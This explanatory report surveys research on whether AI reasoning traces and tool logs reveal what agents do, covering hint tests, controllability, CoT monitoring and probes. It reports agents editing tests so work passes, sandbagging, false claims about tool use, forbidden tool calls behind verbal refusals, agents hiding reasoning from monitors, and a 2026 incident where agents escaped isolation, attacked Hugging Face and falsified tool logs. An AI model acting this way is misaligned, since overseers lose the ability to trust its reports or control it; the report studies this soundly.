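Looking inside a model takes a lot of work for each example, so most of the evidence comes from a test that anyone with access to the trace can run. Researchers plant a clue to the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Here is a made-up example:

1. The researchers ask which metal melts at the lowest temperature: (A) lead, (B) tin, (C) zinc or (D) aluminium. The model picks B, which is correct.
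2. They ask again in a new conversation, adding that a chemistry teacher thinks the answer is A.
3. The model now picks A. Only the teacher's opinion is new, so it probably caused the change. If the model had stayed with B, the researchers would have set the question aside, because a trace has no reason to mention a hint that made no difference.
4. They read the trace. If it says only that people have long melted lead over small fires, it leaves out the real cause and counts as unfaithful. If it says that the teacher probably knows, it counts as faithful.

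If a hint changes 40 answers in this way and 10 of the traces acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Models also change their answers by chance, so careful studies correct for this. If the same model switched four times to the two remaining options, an average of two each, then about two of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version, with six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had influenced them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward,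 it acknowledged this in its traces less than 2% of the time.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier, and 53.9% of the time when it was someone's opinion.

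A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### What the percentages are worth

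Anthropic reported in several system cards that the test no longer worked on its newer models because they rarely followed the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about experiments run by an automated system at Redwood Research, disputes this. All ten Claude models in the study still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less, especially when the hint was wrong.

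Across thirty models from several companies, traces were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because researchers can use a correct hint only on questions the model got wrong at first, and the model might have got some of those right on a second try without the hint. When researchers dropped every question that a model ever solved unaided, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. The remaining gap is mildly reassuring, because an overseer has more reason to worry about a hint that leads a model to a wrong answer.

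The newest GPT-5.6 models look worse because they followed wrong hints more often than most of the other models and rarely mentioned the hints. But OpenAI provides only summaries of their traces, which may leave out mentions that were in the full traces.

The study could not reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated R1's traces as far more faithful than the Anthropic researchers had. When Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to the published one. Similarly, Young's three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into the difference between 25% and 39%. There is much better evidence that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

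Leaving a hint out may also be less serious than the word "unfaithful" suggests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of a given number of attempts would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. The paper takes this as evidence that many traces are incomplete rather than misleading. But the figure stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in black squares or metadata. An overseer reviewing an agent's action, such as deleting a file, also has only the one trace that led up to it.

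OpenAI found a more troubling pattern in GPT-6 Astra. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but even long traces contained what looked like an independent reason for them. Although Astra's traces were less informative than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, its final answers cited the cue more often.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

The hint test assesses a reasoning trace as a whole. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which the model had its answer. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from partway through the network. This shows roughly what the model would answer at that point.

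Let p<sub>t</sub> be the probability this reading gives to the correct answer after step t of the trace. The researchers treat the model as committed when p<sub>t</sub> is above 0.3. Let c<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the trace has stated the answer by then and 0 if it hasn't. For a trace of T steps, their measure of agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(p_t > 0.3) = c_t\,\big]$$

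Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits to an answer at step 3, and that answer first appears in the trace at step 9. The model and the trace agree at steps 1 and 2, when neither has the answer, and at steps 9 and 10, when both do. They disagree at steps 3 through 8, so agreement is 40%.

Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, average agreement was 61.9%. The researchers' detectors sorted the mismatches into five overlapping kinds. In one kind, which covered 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal reading had stopped changing, but the trace went on as if the model were still deliberating. Much of this text did not contribute to the answer. Cutting a trace off at such a step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

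Agreement varied more by task than by model. Averaged across the nine models, it was 75% on a benchmark about tracking shuffled objects, which closely resembles the cup puzzle, but 27% on the ProsQA logic puzzles. Models also tended to gain more from writing a trace on the benchmarks where agreement was lower, though ProsQA accounts for much of that correlation.

A model that reaches its answer early may still have needed the trace to get there, so a trace could help most even where it is least in step with the model's answer. In the ten-step example, the first three steps may have been essential, and only the five between the commitment and the stated answer for show. A trace can therefore start as computation and end as performance, and a reader has trouble seeing where it changes. Three language models that judged the traces from the text alone mostly misclassified the mismatches.

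The logit lens also checks only for the correct answer, and can miss it when the model represents it across several tokens. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the 61.9% figure may not hold for the largest models.

### How many researchers rely on traces

These results matter more because some researchers treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort excerpts by how much they relied on traces as an account of the model's reasoning. In 217 of the papers, a central claim would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Most of these papers used the trace as part of their method, such as reading it to diagnose a model's errors. In 31 papers, the trace supported a claim about safety or oversight.

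The shares were higher in some fields where mistakes have serious consequences, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems. These numbers are too small for fine comparisons. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 papers and put the share for autonomous systems at 17 of 27, so the result depends on how one sorts the papers. A fair estimate is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the literature.

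Barez and colleagues want researchers to test a trace for faithfulness before presenting it as an explanation. They still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring.

### Incomplete but informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that complete faithfulness is the wrong thing to ask of a reasoning trace. The paper compares the trace to a scratchpad. People don't expect a scratchpad to record every thought, but it will contain the important steps if the task is too hard to do without one.

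The hints in Anthropic's original test were so simple that a model could use them in a single forward pass, without needing to write about them. METR adapted the test by replacing the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a brainteaser, which says that the solution plus 4 is the target answer, so the model has to solve the brainteaser to use the clue.

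METR applied two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the model has to acknowledge the clue in its trace. Under relaxed faithfulness, the trace only has to show every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7 to get 23. The trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can follow the calculation.

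Models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. But among 21,272 responses where the model could not have used the clue without writing, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. An automatic detector that saw the trace but not the clue also caught nearly all cases of clue use, including most with trivial clues.

METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. This may have made the models more likely to disclose that they used them. A bigger limitation is that the result is reassuring only about reasoning that a model has to write down, and models need to write down less and less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have needed a trace for a clue that GPT-6 Astra can work out without one. Traces for that clue would then go from almost always being informative to often leaving out the cause.

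### Whether a model can write its trace to order

A trace is also weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there. Researchers call this ability controllability. The CoT-Control test suite measures it by adding an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word, to ordinary benchmark questions. The score is the share of traces in which the model follows the instruction.

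In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* scored 13 reasoning models on how well they followed instructions about their chains of thought. The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control got worse with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one 7-billion-parameter model, training cut the score by more than 90%. If that trend had continued, further training would have made traces more trustworthy in this respect.

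It did not continue with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compares models on traces of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these are the shares that complied:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is quite confident that architectural changes are not responsible, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the traces during training. The increase correlates with Astra's growing ability to answer without a trace.

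That correlation makes sense because a model that needs its trace to reach the answer has to fit its working around the instruction, while a model that doesn't need it can write anything. When asked a history question and told to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace was unrelated to the answer, but remembering a name doesn't take several steps. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. Following an instruction about capital letters is also very different from deceiving an overseer, so a high score is better treated as a warning than as evidence of deception.

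### When words and tool calls disagree

An agent's tool calls can contradict its words. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them to do things the rules forbade. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also called tools to query clinical data and export documents, using forbidden settings.

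The researchers count a gap when the model attempts a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final message and reveals no private data there. All six models did this. They did it in 219 cases even when the prompt told them to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. About a third of the 13,533 runs with forbidden requests used that prompt, so the gap appeared in roughly one in twenty of them.

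Some of these cases may not be hypocrisy. The score uses only the message after the last tool call, so a model might fetch the records, realise what they contain and then decline to pass them on. The refusal would be genuine, but the user would be wrong to conclude from it that nobody had opened the records. In a real system, opening them could itself be a breach.

The share of runs without a forbidden call also varied with the prompt's wording, by 21 to 57 percentage points depending on the model. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the amount of private data in the models' replies, but the models attempted such calls just as often. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses in words could miss both the forbidden calls and the effect of the prompt's wording on them.

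Models also report tool use that never happened. OpenAI tests for this with coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as that the model has completed an action, checked its work or had access to a tool, so the results don't measure how common these claims are in ordinary use. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the task calls for a web search but the search tool is unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. These results suggest that training can reduce false claims about tool use. Such claims are also easier to check than claims about reasoning, because the tool log has no entry for a test run that never took place.

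## What a tool log shows an auditor and what it leaves out

A tool log can expose false claims like these, but it is much less useful for finding out why a model did something.

### An agent that edits the test

In this made-up case, an online shop charges £4.95 for delivery but delivers larger orders free. One of its 12 automated tests fails, and a developer asks an agent to fix the code so that they all pass. This is the tool log:

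| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run_tests | 11 passed, 1 failed. For an order of £50.00, the test expected a charge of 0.00 and got 4.95 |
| 2 | read_file, delivery.py | `return 0.00 if total > 50 else 4.95  # free delivery over £50` |
| 3 | read_file, test_delivery.py | `assert charge(50.00) == 0.00` |
| 4 | edit_file, test_delivery.py | Changed `50.00` to `50.01` |
| 5 | run_tests | 12 passed |

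The agent then tells the developer that all 12 tests now pass. This is true, but the log shows that the agent changed the test and left the code as it was. It also shows that the agent read both files before the edit. Anyone with the original files can repeat the five calls, get the same results and confirm that the shop still charges £4.95 on an order of exactly £50.

The log doesn't settle whether the agent cheated. The developer asked for a fix to the code, but the comment in the code promises free delivery "over £50", so the test may be the part that is wrong. Suppose the agent wrote this between steps 3 and 4:

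> The code should have >= here. But the checkout page uses this function too, and I would have to check that. Changing the test is quicker. This looks like an exercise, so they will probably just count the passes.

It could have made the same five calls after writing this:

> The comment says over £50, so an order of exactly £50 should include a delivery charge. The test has the limit wrong. She did ask for a change to the code, so I'm not sure, but I'll correct the test.

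An auditor who has the trace as well as the log can answer several more questions:

| Question | Log alone | Log with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent change? | One number in the test | The same |
| Had it read the code first? | Yes | The same |
| Does the code still charge for a £50 order? | Yes, and a rerun confirms it | The same |
| What was it trying to do? | Unknown | Get 12 passes, or correct a faulty test |
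| Did it consider fixing the code? | Unknown | Yes in the cheating version, and it rejected the idea |
| Did it have doubts? | It reported none | Yes in the honest version |
| Did it think this was a test of the agent? | Unknown | Yes in the cheating version |

The answers affect what the developer should do next. If the agent misread her request, she can restore the test and tell it to ask before changing tests. If it cheated, she should also check its earlier work.

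The cheating trace is better evidence than the honest one. A model is unlikely to write down a plan to cheat that it doesn't have, so the cheating trace is strong evidence that it had one. The honest trace could be a justification that the model wrote after settling on the edit, since traces can be unfaithful.

### How much a monitor gains from the trace

According to Korbak and colleagues, real models that exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or fall for malicious instructions often write this explicitly in their traces, as in the cheating example. Their paper cites Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) as evidence that a monitor reading the trace can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions. A monitor here is usually another language model that reads the record and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent cheated.

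OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader comparison by Guan and colleagues, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In some, the researchers change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to judge something the researchers can measure independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

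The researchers score monitors with a metric called g-mean², which combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so its square is simply the product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

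Suppose an agent edits the test in 100 runs and fixes the code in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the runs with an edited test and clears 90 of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags no runs scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging runs by coin toss scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If only 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, the monitor that scored 0.72 will catch 8 of them and also flag 99 honest runs, so someone has to review 107 runs to find the 8.

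In almost every setting, monitors that saw the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. More time to reason also helped monitors more when they could see the trace. One exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was trying to please the user, on which monitors did very badly.

Longer traces were easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a model that writes more has more chances to mention what the monitor is looking for. Guan and colleagues also found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, gave the monitor more information. The trace the model wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the reply did, which suggests that models were less forthcoming with the user than in their own reasoning.

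The study was fairly optimistic about the future because reinforcement learning did not noticeably make models harder to monitor in two of OpenAI's large training runs. But it warned that two runs were not much evidence and that larger-scale training might have a different effect.

### What monitors could see in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its trace than earlier models. The company used the same evaluations, with some additions, and compared three kinds of monitor. One saw only the trace, a second saw only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third saw everything.

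When OpenAI did nothing to encourage hiding, monitors that saw only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as traces got longer. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, but its wording sometimes hurt the monitors' performance too. In coding tasks much like the delivery case, Astra tended to describe a workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

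Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but only part of this gain came from a real improvement in Astra's openness. On two sets of questions, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In a test where both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skilfully. Some of the other gains came from monitors misjudging Sol. Overall, monitors that could read the trace still did much better than those that saw only actions.

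That order changed when OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in simulations and, in some tests, to hide it. These are the shares of successful misbehaviour that monitors caught:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Caught from the trace alone | Caught from the trace and actions together |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | 100% | 100% |
| Attack the decoy, after a warning that a monitor would read its trace | Well below 100% | 100% |
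| Secretly sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems | Fewer than for Sol | Nearly all |
| Secretly do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Secretly do badly on programming tasks | 0% | 2.1% |

The two columns are not fully comparable in the last two rows, because OpenAI checked the traces with a monitor built to look for deliberate underperformance but checked the full record with a general-purpose one. So the very low figures on the right don't mean that seeing actions makes a monitor worse.

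In the second row, Astra wrote much less once it knew about the monitor, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. Some of its successful attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, even though OpenAI had allowed it the most reasoning, so the tool log was the only record of them. These results don't show how often Astra would attack unprompted, because OpenAI had to instruct it to attack.

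A monitor with access to the full record can still make mistakes. OpenAI's monitoring system, which alerts the security team to the most serious cases, sometimes gave the simulated sabotage a lower priority. In one run, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the request as a permitted test alongside real work. A specialised monitor with the full record accepted that description. A model's words can therefore make a suspicious action look innocent, as well as the reverse.

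OpenAI also asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra needed written reasoning for these problems, and the monitor with the full record always detected the secret work. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can evade monitoring mostly on tasks it can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden plan without mentioning it. Someone plotting a revolution can keep train times in a notebook without revealing the plot to the secret police who read it. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor was already looking for unrelated mathematics, and it is hard to work on a mathematics problem in writing without writing any mathematics.

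### Why actions give away sabotage but not underperformance

A model can leave a plan out of its reasoning trace, but it can't attack a server without sending something to it. Monitors with access to actions did so well at detecting sabotage because the harmful act is itself evidence.

How much an action reveals depends on how much likelier it is from a model that means harm than from an honest one. In terms of odds,

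$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose a saboteur switches off a monitoring system in 90% of runs, and an honest agent does so by mistake in one run out of 10,000. The action is then 9,000 times as likely to come from a given run by the saboteur as from one by the honest agent, so seeing it turns a slight suspicion of sabotage into near certainty.

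Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, leaves much weaker evidence. Telling Astra to do badly on the test of dangerous knowledge lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The share of wrong answers rose from 15.2% to 31.1%, so each wrong answer only about doubles the odds that the model is sandbagging. An auditor who knew that Astra could score 84.8% would see the pattern clearly after a few hundred questions, but auditors usually don't have that figure, because they run such tests to find out what a model can do.

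A trace could show whether a model lacked an ability or chose not to use it, but Astra can keep that choice out of its trace when instructed to. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". *Astra is hard to monitor* is somewhat more hopeful and suggests giving a model many related tests and looking for inconsistent results, such as failing a task that is easier than others it passes. This method doesn't require access to the trace, but it could miss a model that held back consistently across a whole subject.

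### What traces revealed about the attack on Hugging Face

Outside planned experiments, the best evidence of what reasoning traces add comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

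OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' actions are hard to explain without other evidence. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting it. Instead, many spent days on other schemes, and hundreds broke into another company's systems.

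According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. An investigator who saw only that they had searched private datasets might reasonably have concluded that they were stealing answers. METR looked at the traces of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and found several overlapping motives:

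| Motive in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and METR did not have time to check its work closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

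The traces also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to join. A tool log doesn't record such a decision, so without the trace, this agent would look the same as one that had never considered joining.

Some of this evidence came from outside the agents' private reasoning. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and a tool log would include these because sending them is an action. Some of the messages discussed the scorer openly, so investigators could have learned part of the motive without any reasoning traces. If the incident had involved only one agent, there would have been no such messages.

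### A log that agents had altered

The Hugging Face investigation also found that agents can falsify the log itself. Because the agents expected a scorer to check their transcripts, some looked for ways to misrepresent what had happened. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls.

In one falsified tool call that METR found, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST. Rerunning the command would expose the mismatch, and the agent also noted in its trace that the trick had worked. All the falsified calls METR found were small, obvious trials like this one, though it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor can therefore rely on a tool log only if the agent cannot tamper with the software that produces it.

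The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning traces, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, so the agents had not learned to expect a scorer to look at them. If so, the traces were useful partly because the agents did not expect them to matter, and a model that expects people to read its trace might behave differently.

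Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

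### What an inspectable decision can cost

If a log doesn't record decisions to do nothing, one remedy is to have the agent write down its reasons each time. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested how this affects the decisions. A model follows a conversation between several people and chooses at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong deadline.

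They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and also trained a version of it to give the decision directly. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives speaking and silence equal weight even though silence is much more common:

| Model | Written reasoning | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent (%) | Silent when it should have spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
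| Original | No | 0.096 | 98.9 | 2.6 |
| Original | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2 | 57.9 |
| Trained to decide directly | No | 0.620 | 27.6 | 7.9 |
| Trained to decide directly | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4 | 23.7 |

The best model answered directly and gave no reasons. The original model did best when it produced a trace an auditor could read, but it still missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. This comparison overstates how much a trace hurts performance, because only the direct model had extra training on the task. The test also had only 400 examples, and few of them called for speaking.

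Mendi and Bent tried to close the gap by training the reasoning version too. Reinforcement learning left its score at 0.520 or 0.549, depending on the reward, and they treat both as no real change. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1, in which the model learns nothing from cases where it makes the same wrong choice every time. Another method trained the model only on those of its own traces that had led to the right decision, so it never practised the cases it got wrong. A better training method might still close the gap.

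Turning reasoning on also changed what the models did. The original model, which interrupted almost constantly without reasoning, stayed silent too often with it. An auditor who turns on reasoning to inspect an agent that normally works without it may therefore see it behave quite differently from usual. A tool log from the agent's normal operation would at least record what it did.

### Results that never leave the program

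When an agent puts several steps into one program, some of its work may appear in neither the trace nor the log. Suppose the agent in the delivery case had written this:

```python
for condition in ("> 0", "> 49", ">= 50"):
    set_condition("delivery.py", condition)
    if run_tests().failed == 0:
        print("All tests pass")
        break
```

The program tries three versions of the rule and keeps the first that passes all 12 tests. The first version, free delivery on every order, would fail any test that checks for a delivery charge on a small order. The second, free delivery above £49, would pass if no test covers an order between £49 and £50. The program would then stop before trying the correct rule, and the shop would give free delivery on an order of £49.50.

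The log contains the program and the words "All tests pass", but not which version the program kept or what happened to the others. The agent didn't see this information either, so even a perfectly faithful trace couldn't include it. Programmatic tool calling lets the customer record the program's calls to the customer's own tools, but it doesn't automatically record what the program calculates between those calls.

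This loss is easier to repair than the loss of a trace. An auditor can look at the file, or restore the original and rerun the program with every step printed, as long as the program didn't use random numbers or data that have since changed.

Programs that keep running in the background are harder to follow. METR thinks it undercounted falsified calls partly because they often involved such programs, which Sol had trouble tracking. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident also left scripts that sent messages after the agents had stopped. No reasoning accompanied those messages when they were sent, so any explanation would be much earlier in the transcript, where the agent wrote the script.

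### Who can read which record

An auditor may also lack a trace because the company that made the model won't release it. Access varies a good deal:

| Reader | Tool log | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Company that made the model | Yes, for the use it monitors | Raw text |
| Customer whose software runs the agent | Yes, for its own tools | Usually a summary or nothing |
| Outside evaluator | By agreement | By agreement, sometimes for only a few days |
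| General public | What the company publishes | Excerpts, if any |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Raw text |

Even specialist evaluators don't always get access to a model's reasoning trace. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. It had no access to Sol's traces, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute planned to monitor some tests using summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

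METR had unusually good access, but only at OpenAI's offices. Its private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased the rest. Readers outside OpenAI therefore have to trust METR's reading of most of the evidence about motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such incidents in future, including how the agents' reasoning developed, and that a full investigation could take months.

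Raw text isn't always clear either. The UK AI Security Institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases of uncertain meaning. METR marked parts of its paraphrases as guesses.

Customers are in the weakest position of anyone who has to rely on an agent's work. When outside customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI now monitors both the trace and the actions, but the customers don't receive the raw trace. In the delivery case, the developer would have all five calls and could show that the agent had changed her test. But to find out whether it had cheated or misread the comment, she would need a summary that happened to keep the relevant sentence, or help from the company that made the model.

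## What could make up for a missing trace

In the delivery case, the log did not include the agent's aims, its doubts, or whether it thought the task was a test. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover this information when a trace is short, empty or withheld. Some look for it in the model's hidden states. Others train the model to write more informative traces, or require it to record its reasons in a fixed place.

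### Probing for one fact at a time

The simplest instrument for reading hidden states is a linear probe. An auditor collects hidden states from runs where she already knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent was cheating. She then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. For a new hidden state h, the probe computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

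Suppose h contains two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A probe can pick up information that readers of the text miss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, gave harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tried to predict, from partway through its trace, whether its response would be safe. On the HarmBench benchmark, a probe averaged 71.4% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases, where guessing would score 50%. Two language models that read the trace up to the same point scored 60.5% and 63.8%. The probe also did better on two other benchmarks, though part of its lead may come from being fitted to this task.

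Probes may also recover a model's doubts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear probe could predict from a language model's hidden states whether its answer was correct, while the model's written confidence was almost useless for this.

But a probe detects only what someone built it to detect. To build one, the developer in the delivery case would have needed to suspect test-editing in advance and have examples of agents known to be cheating. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model used it.

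### Decoding latent steps

When a model reasons in hidden states, an auditor would ideally recover the reasoning steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) attempted this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* with two small models based on GPT-2, Coconut and CODI. Both models feed their last hidden state back in as the next input, and both take six latent steps before they answer. CODI learns to do this by matching a hidden state to that of a model that writes out its reasoning.

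The researchers first cut the latent steps short to see whether the models needed them. On school mathematics, the models generally settled on their answer after half to two-thirds of the steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, they gave the same answers with almost no latent steps. On one of those sets, ProsQA, a model that reasoned in writing needed 92% of its steps. Coconut may still search several paths at once on these puzzles, as Hao and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't need its latent steps to do so, so an auditor who decoded them would learn little about where the answer came from.

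The mathematics problems allowed a better test. In one, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The researchers applied the logit lens to each latent step and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then worked backwards from the answer, 70, checking whether 30 and 40 appeared at earlier positions, and so on down to the numbers in the question. These are the percentages of problems for which they found a complete solution:

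| What they searched for | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was right | 93 | 71 |
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was wrong | 36 | 24 |
| Any of five solutions to other problems, when the answer was right | 7 | 2 |

The last row shows that the method doesn't just find whatever numbers it looks for. But the method is less helpful to an auditor than the first row suggests, because she needs to know a correct solution beforehand. She can use it to confirm that the model followed a solution she expected, but not to discover an unexpected one. The method also succeeded less often on problems with more steps. For Coconut, its success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, although there were only 13 five-step problems.

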